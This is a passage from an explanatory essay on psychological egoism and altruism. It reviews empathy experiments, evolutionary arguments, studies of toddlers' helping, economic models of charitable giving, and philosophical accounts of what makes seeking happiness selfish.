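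Students who felt more concern offered more help. But once the researchers took oneness into account, concern no longer significantly predicted helping, while oneness still predicted it strongly. Oneness alone accounted for 30% of the differences in helping, and concern alone for less than 0.5%. The researchers found the same pattern when students imagined that the person had died and left two orphaned children, and when the person needed help with a phone call. They suggested that empathic concern is mainly an emotional signal of oneness, and that oneness is the real reason for helping.

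These results are again correlations, because the researchers decided whom each student would think about but not how much concern or oneness the student felt. People help their sisters more than near strangers for many reasons, including affection, duty and the expectation of help in return, and they also choose more overlapping circles for a sister. Oneness may have predicted helping better than concern did simply because it is a better measure of how close two people are.

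Batson and his colleagues replied the same year, pointing out several problems with the method. They ran two experiments that avoided those problems and found that empathic concern clearly did play a part in helping.

In another experiment, in 2005, Batson had women at the University of Kansas read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a twenty-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as the most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson explains concern for strangers as an extension of the care parents feel for their young. Even if that is wrong, the women probably didn't feel more for the dog than for the student because they saw more of themselves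 in the dog.

Even if people helped because of oneness, this would support egoism only if they mistook the other person for themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, neither the circles nor the word "we" can show that they make this mistake.

Cialdini and colleagues say that people's identities merge, not their bodies, and that if I stub my toe, someone who shares my identity might wince in a different sort of pain from mine. But then she is upset that *I* am hurt, which is what a defender of altruism would say.

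The primatologist Frans de Waal doubts that the distinction between selfish and altruistic motives matters much. Replying to Batson, he wrote that empathy makes another person's situation partly our own, so the line between self and other becomes secondary. But that line is central to the dispute about egoism, because two people can be equally moved by a friend's illness, and one may want the friend to get better while the other wants to stop feeling upset.

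Miyazono and Inarimori offer what may be the most sensible interpretation of merging. They suggest that when we empathise with someone, we start to think of the two of us as a group and want things to go well for *us*. They call the resulting help altruistic at the level of the individual and egoistic at the level of the group. This may be a good description of how teammates or families feel, but it doesn't support psychological egoism. Someone who ultimately wants things to go well for *us* wants, as part of that, for them to go well for the other person, just as Liz wanted a game of tennis that she and Tracy would both enjoy.

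### Fear of God and other untested explanations

Sealed envelopes can hide a student's decision from the experimenter and from Janet, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that many people believe in a God who knows everything they do and may punish them for failing to help. If they also believe that he is more likely to punish them for neglecting someone they feel sorry for, they might help Janet or Elaine only to avoid punishment. This would explain the results of the 1981 and 1986 experiments as well as altruism does, and nobody had tested it systematically when the entry was written.

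The explanation predicts that empathic concern should lead to more helping among believers than among people with no religion. But Klimecki and colleagues cite research by Laura Saslow and others, who found that compassion predicted generosity more strongly among less religious people. This research didn't test fear of God, and religious people may help for reasons that don't depend on how they feel at the time. Still, if fear of God were the main reason sympathetic people help, we would hardly expect sympathy to matter more among less religious people.

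Batson calls the endless supply of possible alternative explanations the "open set" problem, and admits that it makes his conclusion provisional. He thinks new alternatives become less likely as the evidence grows more extensive and varied, until it is sensible to act as if altruism exists.

Cialdini and colleagues object that Batson's team ruled out selfish motives in separate situations: the wish to escape distress in one, the fear of disapproval in another, and guilt and sadness in others. Different selfish motives may operate in different situations. The women who took Elaine's shocks might have been avoiding guilt, and the students who volunteered to meet Janet might have been avoiding sadness. To rule out egoism, an experiment would have to block all of these motives at once.

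This is a fair criticism of each experiment on its own, but it makes egoism less attractive. The egoist must now say that whenever an experimenter removes one selfish motive, another happens to be strong enough to produce the same amount of helping.

Some experiments challenge several egoistic explanations at once. Batson describes one by Mark Sibicky and his colleagues in which help would benefit a person in the short term but, in one version, might also harm her in the long term. In that version, participants who felt empathic concern helped less than the others. It is hard to see why they would have helped less if they wanted praise or the warm feeling of giving. Someone who cared about the person would have had a good reason to hold back.

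### Principles, norms and habits

Even if the students who offered to meet Janet had no selfish motive, they might simply have wanted to do the right thing.

The 2024 replication offers a hint of this. McCauley and colleagues asked students how far they agreed with the *principle of care*, the idea that people should help those in need. Students who agreed more strongly offered more time in private, but their agreement made much less difference in public. Students who thought it important to show others that they were moral offered more time only when others would know. The researchers conclude that the principle of care reflects genuine concern for strangers in need. But a student who holds this principle might offer help simply to live up to it. Janet would benefit just as much, but Batson would classify the student's motive as principlism rather than altruism.

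Besides moral principles, people follow *norms*, their culture's rules about what to do in a particular situation, such as how to behave at a funeral or whom to offer a seat on the bus. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people have ultimate desires to comply with the norms they grew up with. If so, a woman might offer to take Elaine's place because that is what one does when a girl is upset and somebody asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that defenders of altruism have not begun to rule out explanations like this.

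In 1990, John Dovidio and his colleagues published an experiment in which they induced empathy for a young woman by asking people to take her perspective on one of her two quite different problems. People who felt empathy were more likely to help her, but only with the problem they had been thinking about. A general norm of helping people in trouble would have applied to both problems. A more specific norm might still fit the result, but it would have to be a norm of helping with whatever trouble one has sympathised with.

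Habit is a more awkward possibility, because someone who helps out of habit may not have an ultimate desire of any kind. The neuroscientists Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argue that people sometimes repeat whatever has been rewarded in the past, without considering what it will lead to now. Someone who has learned from years of thanks and smiles to say yes to requests for help may also say yes in a sealed envelope, where no one will thank them. So the fact that people still helped when the experimenters removed the reward doesn't show that they wanted anything, either for Janet or for themselves.

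The Stanford Encyclopedia says that egoism is false if some helping comes from habit. That is true of the claim that people *do* everything for their own good, but psychological egoism in the strict sense is about ultimate desires, so a habit that involves no desire is not a counterexample to it. Habit also doesn't fully explain the experiments. The experimenters randomly assigned women to see Elaine as similar to themselves or as different, so the two groups must have had much the same habits. Yet ten women in the first group took the shocks when they could have left, and only two in the second group did. Habit could explain that difference only if sympathy triggered the habit.

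## Evidence from evolution, young children and charitable giving

Batson's experiments involve strangers, so they provide the least evidence about our motives toward the people we are surest we love. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson turned to evolution for help with these cases, arguing that natural selection probably gave human parents an ultimate desire for their children's good. Many people expect evolution to support egoism instead, usually because they confuse two meanings of "altruism".

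### Altruism without a mind

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's reproductive success and raises another's. This *biological altruism* is puzzling, because genes that lead animals to sacrifice their own reproduction ought to die out. Some biologists think every apparent case will turn out to be something else. Michael Ghiselin, one of these sceptics, wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Others have argued that biological altruism can evolve under the right conditions.

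Even if Ghiselin was right about biology, psychological egoism doesn't follow, because the biological definition doesn't mention motives. Stich (2006) points out in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* that a plant could be a biological altruist, although it has no desires. A mother who ultimately wants her daughter to recover from an illness is a psychological altruist, but nursing her daughter isn't biologically altruistic, since it helps the mother's genes survive.

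Biologists measure reproductive success in different ways. Suppose a woman saves three nephews who would otherwise have died, and has one child fewer as a result. She has made a sacrifice if we count her descendants, but she has gained if we count copies of her genes, because a child carries half of her genes and each nephew about a quarter. We can't learn from either count whether she loves her nephews.

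The evolutionary and psychological meanings of "selfish" are easy to confuse. The Association for Psychological Science's teaching guide *Do You Believe in Altruism?* lists protecting one's offspring to continue one's genetic line as an example of a self-interested motive. Some people may have had that motive, but most parents who pull a child out of the road just want to keep the child from being run over. Passing on their genes is an effect of protecting their children, and it explains why such parents are common.

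### A parent who wants to feel better

Sober and Wilson avoided the dispute about biological altruism by discussing parental care, which almost everyone agrees natural selection has favoured. Human children need a great deal of help for many years. If parents provide it because of what they want, selection must have favoured parents with suitable desires. Sober and Wilson considered three ways this could work:

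1. Parents ultimately want their children to do well.
2. Parents ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but they feel good when their children do well and bad when they don't.
3. Parents have both kinds of ultimate desire.

Natural selection can only favour a mechanism that some ancestors already had, and it tends to favour mechanisms that are reliable and use little energy. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that the altruistic mechanism was less available or used more energy than the hedonistic one. They thought it was more reliable, so they concluded that the first or third arrangement was more likely to have evolved than the second.

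To see why reliability might differ, suppose Ruth's son Sam has a fever. If she is an altruist, she believes he needs help, wants to do whatever will help him most, works out what that is and does it. Stich describes two ways a hedonist might end up doing the same. She might believe she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. Or Sam's fever might make her feel bad now, in which case she must also notice the feeling, know what caused it and believe that helping Sam will stop it.

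Sober and Wilson argued that this second hedonistic process has more ways to fail. Ruth might sometimes not feel bad when Sam is ill, or not feel bad enough to help, since the pleasure of seeing a child thrive has to outweigh the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream. They added that two independent motives for helping would be safer than one, just as backup systems make a spacecraft safer.

Stich answers that natural selection has solved similar problems many times. It gave us fear, for example, rather than an ultimate desire to take protective action whenever we believe we are in danger. Fear also depends on a link between a belief and a feeling, and it also has to be the right strength. A tiger on the path must frighten us much more than the prospect of stubbing a toe as we run away. Altruistic parents would need some adjustment too, since their desire to help their children would have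 to outweigh their other ultimate desires. Backups use resources, and people have no spare heart or liver.

These replies seem right. The comparison with fear is especially useful because it shows that natural selection doesn't always produce the mechanism with the fewest steps.

### What if helping doesn't make her feel better?

Sober and Wilson's best argument is about learning. Suppose Ruth sits up with Sam all night and feels worse at dawn than at midnight. If she was helping only to feel better, she has evidence that it doesn't work, and after enough nights like this she should stop. They say a hedonist's desire to help would survive such evidence only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". An altruist's desire could survive without the illusion, because she never expected helping to make her feel good.

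Stich thinks they overlook the possibility that Ruth will blame her choice of remedy instead of giving up on helping. But he agrees that a hedonistic parent's care depends on a belief about her own feelings, and that experience, bad advice or an odd theory could destroy that belief and the care with it. He calls this a powerful and original argument.

Stich replies that the crucial "belief" may not be an ordinary belief. Many psychologists think the mind contains belief-like states that we can't observe in ourselves and that evidence hardly affects. The rules of grammar are an example, since a speaker can have completely mistaken opinions about the grammar of her own language and still speak it perfectly well. Perhaps parents have a similar built-in assumption that they will feel bad unless they help their children. Ruth would then go on helping whatever her nights were like, and the hedonistic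 mechanism would be as reliable as the altruistic one. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled this out.

An egoist who relied on a belief that no experience could change seemed earlier to be protecting the theory from evidence. Stich's version is more defensible because there is independent evidence for such states in other parts of the mind. But nobody has found such a state concerning the pains of neglecting one's children, so Stich has shown only that one could exist.

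It is also debatable whether Ruth's desire would then be instrumental. Stich thinks it would, because she has it only as a result of another desire and an assumption connecting the two. But someone who wants her car keys in order to drive to an espresso bar will stop wanting them if she learns the bar has closed. Ruth would still want Sam to get better even if she were sincerely convinced that his recovery would do nothing for her. In that respect her desire is much more like an ultimate one. If egoism is true only because of assumptions that never affect what parents would do, it is less troubling than it first appeared.

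### Bonds that suppress self-interest

A more recent evolutionary theory, *selective investment theory*, begins with relationships. The psychologist Stephanie Brown developed it with her father. She trained under Robert Cialdini, who argued against Batson, and much of her early work aimed to show that altruistic motivation doesn't exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Evidence of Altruism in Turbulent Times*, she changed her mind while reading the literature and analysing her own data. *Does Altruism Exist?* (Brown, Brown and Cavallino, 2026) reviews the debate and presents the theory.

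One theory is that close social bonds evolved because they led people to help those on whom their own survival and reproduction depended, even when helping required great sacrifice. It applies to people with "fitness interdependence", whose reproductive success rises and falls together. Parents have this relationship with their children, and so may couples or members of a small group who face the same dangers. Ancestors who stopped to weigh their own interests each time a partner or child needed rescuing would often have helped too late or too little. According to the theory, a bond prevents this by suppressing self-interest when the other person is in need.

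Brown and her colleagues also connect bonds with dopamine and the hormone oxytocin. Studies of other animals have linked parental care to a part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Brown says that when we help people we are bonded to, our brains suppress the pursuit of rewards and interrupt our responses to threat and stress.

Interdependence explains why people would be disposed to help, but a hedonist can accept this and add that their bond with others works by making others' suffering painful to them. The evidence about oxytocin has the same problem, because the hormone might help produce an ultimate desire for a child's good or might make looking after a child feel good.

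The suppression of rewards is better evidence, since a mother who ignores her hunger while rescuing a child isn't pursuing every pleasure available. However, she might do so because her distress about the child is worse than her hunger. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the escape experiments with people who are close to each other instead of strangers.

### Could altruism be a local custom?

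In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) accepts for the sake of argument that Batson has shown some people are altruists, and asks which people are. Batson's participants were all American and nearly all college students, whose results in psychological experiments often differ from those of people elsewhere. So ultimate desires for other people's good might be common in some societies and rare in others, like skill at throwing an American football.

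This could happen because people acquire new ultimate desires as they grow up, as the girl whose parents praised her for feeding the cat may have done. Another philosopher, Chandra Sripada, has suggested that natural selection gave us a mechanism for acquiring ultimate desires to follow local norms, because people who live together benefit from following the same rules. In a society whose norms require helping, people would then come to want to help for its own sake.

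Stich counts their help as altruistic, but that depends on what the mechanism makes them want. Someone who ultimately wants the hungry visitor to have a meal is an altruist, even if she acquired this desire from her neighbours, but someone who ultimately wants to obey the rule about helping is not, and neither is the man who returns a book because he promised to. Stich also allows that natural selection may have produced some kinds of altruism, such as parents' concern for their children, and that culture may have produced others.

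### The clothespin on the floor

Toddlers have had less time than college students to absorb their society's norms, so psychologists have looked at whether they help of their own accord. In a 2006 study, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 eighteen-month-olds, and 22 helped at least once. For example, when an experimenter hanging up washing dropped a clothespin and reached for it without success, children would pick it up and hand it to him. They rarely did this when he had thrown the clothespin down on purpose, so they were not just fetching things for fun.

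The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in later experiments, young children helped even when they had to leave a new toy or get past obstacles, and even when their parents were out of the room. Chimpanzees sometimes help spontaneously too, which suggests that the tendency to help may be older than our species.

Warneken and Tomasello also tested whether rewards would encourage helping. In a 2008 study of twenty-month-olds, they gave some children a material reward each time they helped, praised others and gave the rest no response. When the rewards stopped, the children who had been getting them helped less than those who had received no response. This is hard to explain if children start out helping only to get things.

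This finding doesn't rule out a subtler kind of egoism. The Encyclopedia points out that the children may have helped at first because they liked seeing an adult pleased with them, and that the rewards may then have led them to expect something in return. It adds that parents may have rewarded them for helping long before the experiment. But it also says that children seem to learn to manage their reputations only when they are older, which makes a desire for approval somewhat less likely. It concludes that these studies do much less than Batson's to rule out selfish motives.

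A toddler might also want something that is neither selfish nor altruistic. She may just want the clothespin to end up where it was meant to go, as some adults can't leave a picture hanging crooked. The comparison with the deliberately thrown clothespin doesn't rule this out, because a clothespin thrown on the floor on purpose is already where the thrower wanted it.

Other researchers have looked for signs of concern in even younger children. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another to climb a hill over one who pushed it down. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of these, 49% chose the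 helper, about what we would expect from random choices. When an object replaced the climber, 56% chose the character that pushed it up, which was also not significantly different from chance.

This is strong evidence that the hill experiment doesn't reveal a reliable preference at that age. It has little bearing on toddlers who fetch clothespins, because preferring a helpful character is different from helping. Even a clear preference for helpers would have been poor evidence of altruism, since helpful companions are useful to have around.

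### The warm glow of giving

Charitable giving raises a question similar to the one about the clothespin. A donor to a food bank may want people to have food, or she may want the pleasure of giving it. If she only wants people to have food, she should be just as happy if someone else pays for it.

The economist James Andreoni turned this into a mathematical model in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). He supposed that a donor's choices can depend on three quantities:

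- *x*, what she has left to spend on herself;
- *G*, the total that the charity receives from everybody;
- *g*, her own gift.

Someone who cares only about *x* and *G* is a "pure altruist" in Andreoni's terminology. Someone who cares only about *x* and *g* gets a *warm glow* from giving, however much the charity receives. Someone who cares about all three is an "impure altruist", which Andreoni thought was the most realistic description.

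We can distinguish these motives by seeing how a donor responds when others give more. Suppose two women each have $100. Altruistic Alice wants the charity to receive a fifth of the sum of her money and other people's gifts. Glowing Gloria wants to give away a fifth of her own money, whatever anyone else does.

| | Alice gives | Gloria gives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gives | $20 | $20 |
| Others give $10 | $12 | $20 |
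| The state takes $10 from her in tax and gives it to the charity | $10 | $18 |

In the second row, Alice has $100 and the charity already has $10, so she wants it to end up with a fifth of $110, or $22, and gives the missing $12. In the third row she has $90 and the charity has $10. She still wants it to have $20, so she cuts her gift by exactly the amount of the tax. Economists call this complete *crowding out*. Gloria gives a little less only because the tax has made her poorer. An impure altruist cuts her gift by more than Gloria does but less than Alice does.

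### Paying for the food bank in a brain scanner

In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (2007), William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while money moved from their accounts to a local food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse others.

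Areas of the brain that respond to rewards became more active when the food bank gained money, even when the women had no choice about it. The women whose brains responded more strongly to the food bank's gains also gave more often when they could choose. These results look like what Andreoni calls pure altruism. But the response was stronger when the women gave voluntarily, which fits the idea of a warm glow from giving.

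The extra activity might instead arise because people like having a choice. The compulsory transfers are more interesting, because the women could hardly have been proud of paying them, yet they still seem to have taken some pleasure in the food bank having more money. But as Moore's example of the glass of port shows, taking pleasure in the thought of something doesn't make that pleasure our aim. We can't tell from the scans whether the women wanted the food bank to have the money for the sake of that feeling.

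### Books for one child

Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie tested Andreoni's prediction directly in *Why Do People Give?* (2017). They paired each participant with a different child whose home had been damaged by fire. The participant could spend some of her money on books for this child. The researchers varied the fixed amount that a foundation would also contribute.

Sometimes the foundation gave $4 and the participant had $46. At other times it gave $10 and the participant had $40, as if the state had taxed her $6 and given it to the child. A pure altruist would cut her gift by $6, and on average the participants came close to doing so. The researchers then raised the foundation's gift from $28 to $34, again leaving the participant with $6 less, and the participants cut their gifts by only about $5.

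Impure altruism predicts this pattern. When a child has few books, another one matters a great deal, and the donor cares mainly about how many the child has. As others provide more, each additional book matters less, and the pleasure of giving, or warm glow, becomes a larger part of the reason to give. The researchers concluded that warm glow was weak in their experiment and that concern for what the child received explained most of the giving.

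The design probably favoured this result, because each participant could see exactly what her gift would do and knew that no other participant would help her child. Someone who sends $20 to a charity with a million donors makes hardly any difference to its total. If she were a pure altruist, she could leave the giving to others. Many people give anyway, which suggests that warm glow, or a sense of duty, matters more outside the laboratory.

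### Altruism in economics and in philosophy

Even if every donor behaved like Alice, psychological egoism could still be true. Suppose a donor wants the child to have books only because the thought of a child with none would spoil her evening. Like Alice, she will be content to let the foundation buy them. Economists are interested in what people prefer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on one common use of "altruism" in the social sciences, a preference for helping others counts even if it is only a means to the helper's own pleasure.

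The experiment counts against the theory that people give mainly for the satisfaction of having given, a popular form of egoism that many people use to explain other people's donations. The egoist can still claim that donors want relief from unpleasant thoughts, a motive that Stocks's experiment on psychological escape tested in a different setting.

A donor like Gloria wouldn't prove the egoist right either. She keeps giving when others give more, but perhaps she does so because she believes that everyone should give away a fifth of their income. Or, like Nate at Brenda's car crash, she may ultimately want to be the one who helps, which isn't an egoistic desire. In Andreoni's equations, *g* stands for anything that makes a person's own gift matter to her, and a pleasant feeling is only one possibility.

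Some donors do seem to care a lot about results. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied 119 "effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with its donations, and 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists reported giving away an average of 15.6% of their income and the organ donors 10.5%, compared with 3.7% among 176 similar people from the general population. Both groups also judged people more favourably for helping distant strangers instead of doing less good for those closer to them.

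Someone who wanted only the glow of giving would have little reason to spend an evening comparing charities, since she could feel generous after putting money in the first collecting tin she saw. Perhaps she can't feel generous until she has checked that the money will do some good. But then her glow depends on what happens to other people, and she has to find out what would help them before she can enjoy it.

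## When seeking happiness is selfish

Even if a donor can't feel generous without first checking that her money will do some good, she may still be giving in order to feel generous. Lincoln would have called her selfish, as he called himself after rescuing the piglets. Whether he would be right depends partly on her motive and partly on what "selfish" means.

On the strictest account, an act is selfish if the person ultimately does it for her own happiness. This has some plausibility, since a man who learns that a friend visited him in hospital only to feel like a good person will probably think less of the visits. But it also counts a harmless nap as selfish.

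Defenders of the strict account can reply that they don't mean "selfish" as a criticism. But then they are using the word to mean only "self-interested", and nobody need worry about being selfish in that sense. "Everyone is selfish" sounds alarming because we hear it as blame, and psychological hedonism doesn't show that everyone is to blame.

In ordinary use, a selfish person gives her own interests too much weight against other people's. A nap is selfish if the napper was supposed to be watching a toddler in the bath, but not if nobody needed him, although he wanted the same thing in both cases. People can also give their own interests too little weight. Feinberg mentions that Butler wished people were more selfish. Butler was thinking of those who ruin themselves, and often others too, out of passions such as revenge. A calmer concern for their own happiness would have stopped them.

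### If the visit would do less good

Anna's choice between a concert and visiting a sick friend is a useful test of the ordinary account. Suppose her friend has only a cold and will sleep through most of the visit, so Anna's company is worth 3 to the friend instead of 12.

| | Anna's happiness | Friend's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the concert | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sit with the friend | 6 | 3 | 9 |

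The concert now produces more happiness in total, so Anna can enjoy her evening without favouring herself at all.

We can work out how little Anna would have to care about her friend to prefer the concert. Let *w* be the weight she gives to each unit of her friend's happiness, where 1 means that it counts as much as a unit of her own. She prefers the concert if

10 > 6 + *w* × (her friend's gain).

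In the original example, where the friend gains 12, Anna would go to the concert only if she counted her friend's happiness at less than a third of her own. In the new example, where the friend gains 3, she would go as long as she counted it at less than one and a third times her own, so even someone who cared slightly more about her friend than about herself would go.

It is harder to say how low *w* can be before Anna is selfish. If the friend would gain 5, the visit produces 11 and the concert 10, so a utilitarian would tell Anna to visit. But she would prefer the concert if *w* were below 0.8, and most people wouldn't call her selfish for valuing a friend's happiness three quarters as much as her own. A person can therefore fall short of what utilitarians ask without being selfish in the ordinary sense.

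We also can't infer *w* from what Anna does. Suppose she goes to the concert without considering her friend, and would have gone even if the friend had been desperate for company. With these figures she happens to do what is best overall, but she is still selfish.

A psychological hedonist may object that *w* is always zero, because nobody ultimately wants anyone else's happiness. In one sense that would be true, but Anna's own happiness can still depend on other people's, and the 6 she gets from the visit already includes any pleasure she takes in being kind. By his own account, Lincoln wanted only peace of mind, yet a sow's distress made him stop a coach. If hedonism were true, we would still need a word for people who can be perfectly content while their neighbours suffer, and "selfish" would be the obvious choice.

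### Good self-love

Whether seeking happiness is selfish seems to depend on where a person finds it, which is close to Aristotle's view. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book IX, chapter 8), he asks whether people should love themselves most. He says that "self-lover" is a term of reproach because people apply it to those who grab more than their share of money, honours and bodily pleasures, which people fight over. A good person wants to act finely, and doing so benefits both himself and others. Aristotle concludes that a good person ought to love himself and a bad person ought not to, because a bad person who follows his passions will harm both himself and his neighbours.

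Aristotle applies this even to great sacrifices. When a good man gives away money so that his friends will have more, they get the money and he gets the nobility of giving it, which Aristotle considers the greater good. Someone who dies for others prefers one great and noble act to many trivial ones.

An egoist may be delighted to hear this, since the good man seems to be out for the best share after all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers do count Aristotle as a psychological egoist, though it allows for other readings. The main reason to doubt the egoistic reading is that Aristotle also says that we wish a friend well for the friend's own sake. Giving money away just to acquire some nobility doesn't seem very noble, so the good man probably gets his reward only if he wasn't giving for it. Aristotle adds that it can be nobler to let a friend do the fine deed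 than to do it oneself. (Characteristically, he thinks that the one who steps aside then gets the greater share of nobility.)

Butler thought people set self-love against benevolence because they think of happiness as if it were property. If I give you a field, I have one fewer, but I may enjoy an afternoon I give you as much as one I spend alone. For Butler, happiness comes from getting the particular things we want, which can include another person's good as well as honour. He concluded that benevolence conflicts with self-love no more than any other particular desire does.

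Helping others can still conflict with one's own happiness. Anna gives up 4 units of happiness if she sits with her friend. But an ambitious man may give up far more to pursue a title, and nobody concludes that ambition is the opposite of self-love.

Whether seeking happiness is selfish depends on more than where we find it. Suppose a painter cares only about his pictures and leaves his wife to bring up four children on her earnings. He isn't greedy for money, honours or comfort, but most people would call him selfish because he gives far too much weight to what he wants and too little to what his family needs. People who find their happiness in other people's good are less likely to be selfish, but we still have to consider how their choices affect everyone else.

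Consider Tom, who serves lunch at a homeless shelter on Saturdays and loves it. On the strict account, he is selfish if he ultimately goes for the enjoyment, but not if he goes so that people will be fed and happens to enjoy it. Aristotle would take Tom's enjoyment as a good sign, since he thought a truly generous person enjoys acting generously. On the ordinary account, whether Tom is selfish depends on what he does when his enjoyment conflicts with what the shelter needs. Suppose the shelter has plenty of people to serve lunch but nobody to scrub the pans. If Tom insists on serving, he is being a little selfish, even though he has given up his Saturday. If he scrubs the pans, he isn't, even if he volunteered because he thought he would enjoy it.

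### What people think of happy helpers

Psychologists have tested whether people hold a helper's pleasure against him. In *Selfish or Selfless?*, Barasch, Levine and colleagues (2014) ran six experiments on how people judge donors who feel emotion about giving. In one, 241 people saw a questionnaire supposedly filled in by a donor to a mosquito-net charity, who had rated how much giving produced "a warm, positive feeling", from not at all to extremely. The stronger the feeling, the more moral people thought the donor was, and the more they thought he genuinely cared about others. They also thought the feeling motivated him more, and apparently saw no contradiction in this.

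In another experiment, 276 people read about Jeff, who gives money to a soup kitchen after reading an article about hungry families. Some read that he expected to feel happy, to get a tax break or to see his name in the local newspaper. Others read that he expected no such benefit. All the participants then rated his moral character from 1 to 7.

| Possible benefit | Jeff expects it | Jeff doesn't expect it |
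|---|---|---|
| Feeling happy | 6.04 | 5.66 |
| A tax break | 5.33 | 6.16 |
| His name in the newspaper | 5.04 | 6.24 |

Expecting a tax break or publicity lowered Jeff's rating, but expecting to feel happy raised it. This may be partly because a man who expects to feel nothing when he feeds hungry families seems rather cold.

The newspaper comparison has a different problem. The Jeff who expected no publicity gave anonymously, so the two Jeffs differed in what they did as well as in what they expected. The psychologists Woo and Feldman noticed this when they planned a replication with 1,164 participants, and they changed the story so that only Jeff's expectations would vary. Espinosa (2024), in *Understanding how motives and emotions driving prosocial actions impact the moral assessment*, describes their plan, which reviewers accepted before any data existed.

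People don't give credit for feelings alone. Barasch's team showed 470 people a record of how distressed someone had been by a video about hungry children. Some also learned whether he had then given a $2 bonus to the children or taken a gift card for himself. If he gave the bonus, people rated him more highly when he had been very distressed (5.41) than when he hadn't (4.92). If he took the gift card, his distress made no significant difference to his rating.

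Expecting a benefit is different from acting to get it. *Good deeds gone bad* (Carlson and Zaki, 2018) varied whether a benefit was the motive for a good deed or only a result of it. In its second experiment, 406 people read eight short stories about people such as Jane, who gave blood. In some versions, Jane did this *in order to* get a gift card, impress her friends, feel good or help someone in need. In others, one of these things happened *as a result*. Participants rated the people in the stories, their actions and their motives on a scale from −5 (extremely selfish) to 5 (extremely altruistic).

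| What came of helping | As a side effect | As the motive |
|---|---|---|
| A material benefit, such as a gift card | 2.66 | −0.96 |
| A social benefit, such as impressing friends | 2.65 | −0.48 |
| Good feelings | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Help for someone else | 3.25 | 3.80 |

When the stories mentioned no benefit or motive, the average rating was 3.27. Another group read about people doing ordinary things, such as going to see a new film, and gave them an average rating of 0.32. An earlier experiment with 287 people found a similar pattern for benefits and motives. Harrell and Traeger (2026), in *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*, replicated the main findings.

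The film-goers' rating counts against the strict account. People normally go to films to enjoy themselves, yet participants rated the film-goers as neither selfish nor altruistic. A helper who acted in order to feel good was rated about 0.9 points less altruistic than one who acted for someone else's sake, but she was still far on the altruistic side. If people thought that acting for one's own happiness was selfish in itself, her rating should have been close to that of the woman who wanted a gift card.

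However, the participants may not have believed that good feelings were all Jane wanted. Giving blood is a strange way to cheer yourself up unless you care whether someone gets the blood, and Barasch's experiments suggest that people see a warm feeling as a sign that the giver cares. They might have judged Jane more harshly if she would gladly have skipped the appointment and taken a pill that produced the same feeling.

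### Does giving make people happier?

In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton published an influential experiment. They gave 46 people $5 or $20 and told them to spend it either on themselves or on someone else by the end of the day. Those who spent it on someone else were happier afterwards. But the sample was tiny, and the result was barely statistically significant.

The same researchers and others later ran larger, preregistered experiments, which Aknin and colleagues (2020) report in *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* In the first, 712 students bought the same bag of treats either for themselves or for a sick child at a local hospital. Those who bought for a child were happier, and gratitude can't explain the result because the students never met the child. In the second, 1,950 adults remembered spending money either on themselves or on someone else, and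 the two groups didn't differ in happiness. The researchers then repeated this experiment with 5,199 people and a more engaging task, and found that those who remembered spending on someone else were slightly happier.

Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, followed the original study more closely. They gave $10 each to 133 students at Berkeley. Students who spent the money on other people were not significantly happier on the original measure of happiness, but they were when asked directly how happy they felt just after spending it. The original measure combines overall happiness with feelings such as being alert, determined and attentive, so the direct question may be the better measure. However, it also makes it easier for students to guess what the experimenters hope to hear.

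*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* reviews all 15 published preregistered experiments and concludes that spending on others does bring an emotional benefit, although the evidence looks somewhat mixed. That seems reasonable for small gifts and momentary happiness, but we can learn little from it about whether someone who gives away a tenth of her salary will have a happier life. The pleasure of giving may start early in life. In *Toddlers are happier giving treats to others than receiving them*, Dolan (2026) reports a recent study in which toddlers showed more happiness when they shared treats than when they got them.

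None of this shows that people give *in order to* be happy. The experimenters chose which students would buy for a sick child, and perhaps those students felt better because they cared about sick children. But the results do give anyone who wants to be happy a reason to spend some money on others. Suppose Clare reads about them and starts buying presents for her sister, purely to cheer herself up.

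### The paradox of hedonism

Butler would have expected Clare to be disappointed. He wrote that if self-love leaves room for no other motive, we can't enjoy anything. Sidgwick later named this problem the *paradox of hedonism*: people who care only about their own pleasure tend not to get much of it.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill concluded from his own experience that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake. He had grown up expecting to spend his life reforming society. When he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and became depressed for months. He later wrote in his autobiography, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," though he still believed that happiness was the purpose of life.

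Feinberg imagines a man called Jones who is bored by science, mountains, novels, sport and conversation, and is indifferent to the misery of millions of people. His one passion is to be happy. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to fail, and that the people who do have happy lives must therefore want things other than their own happiness.

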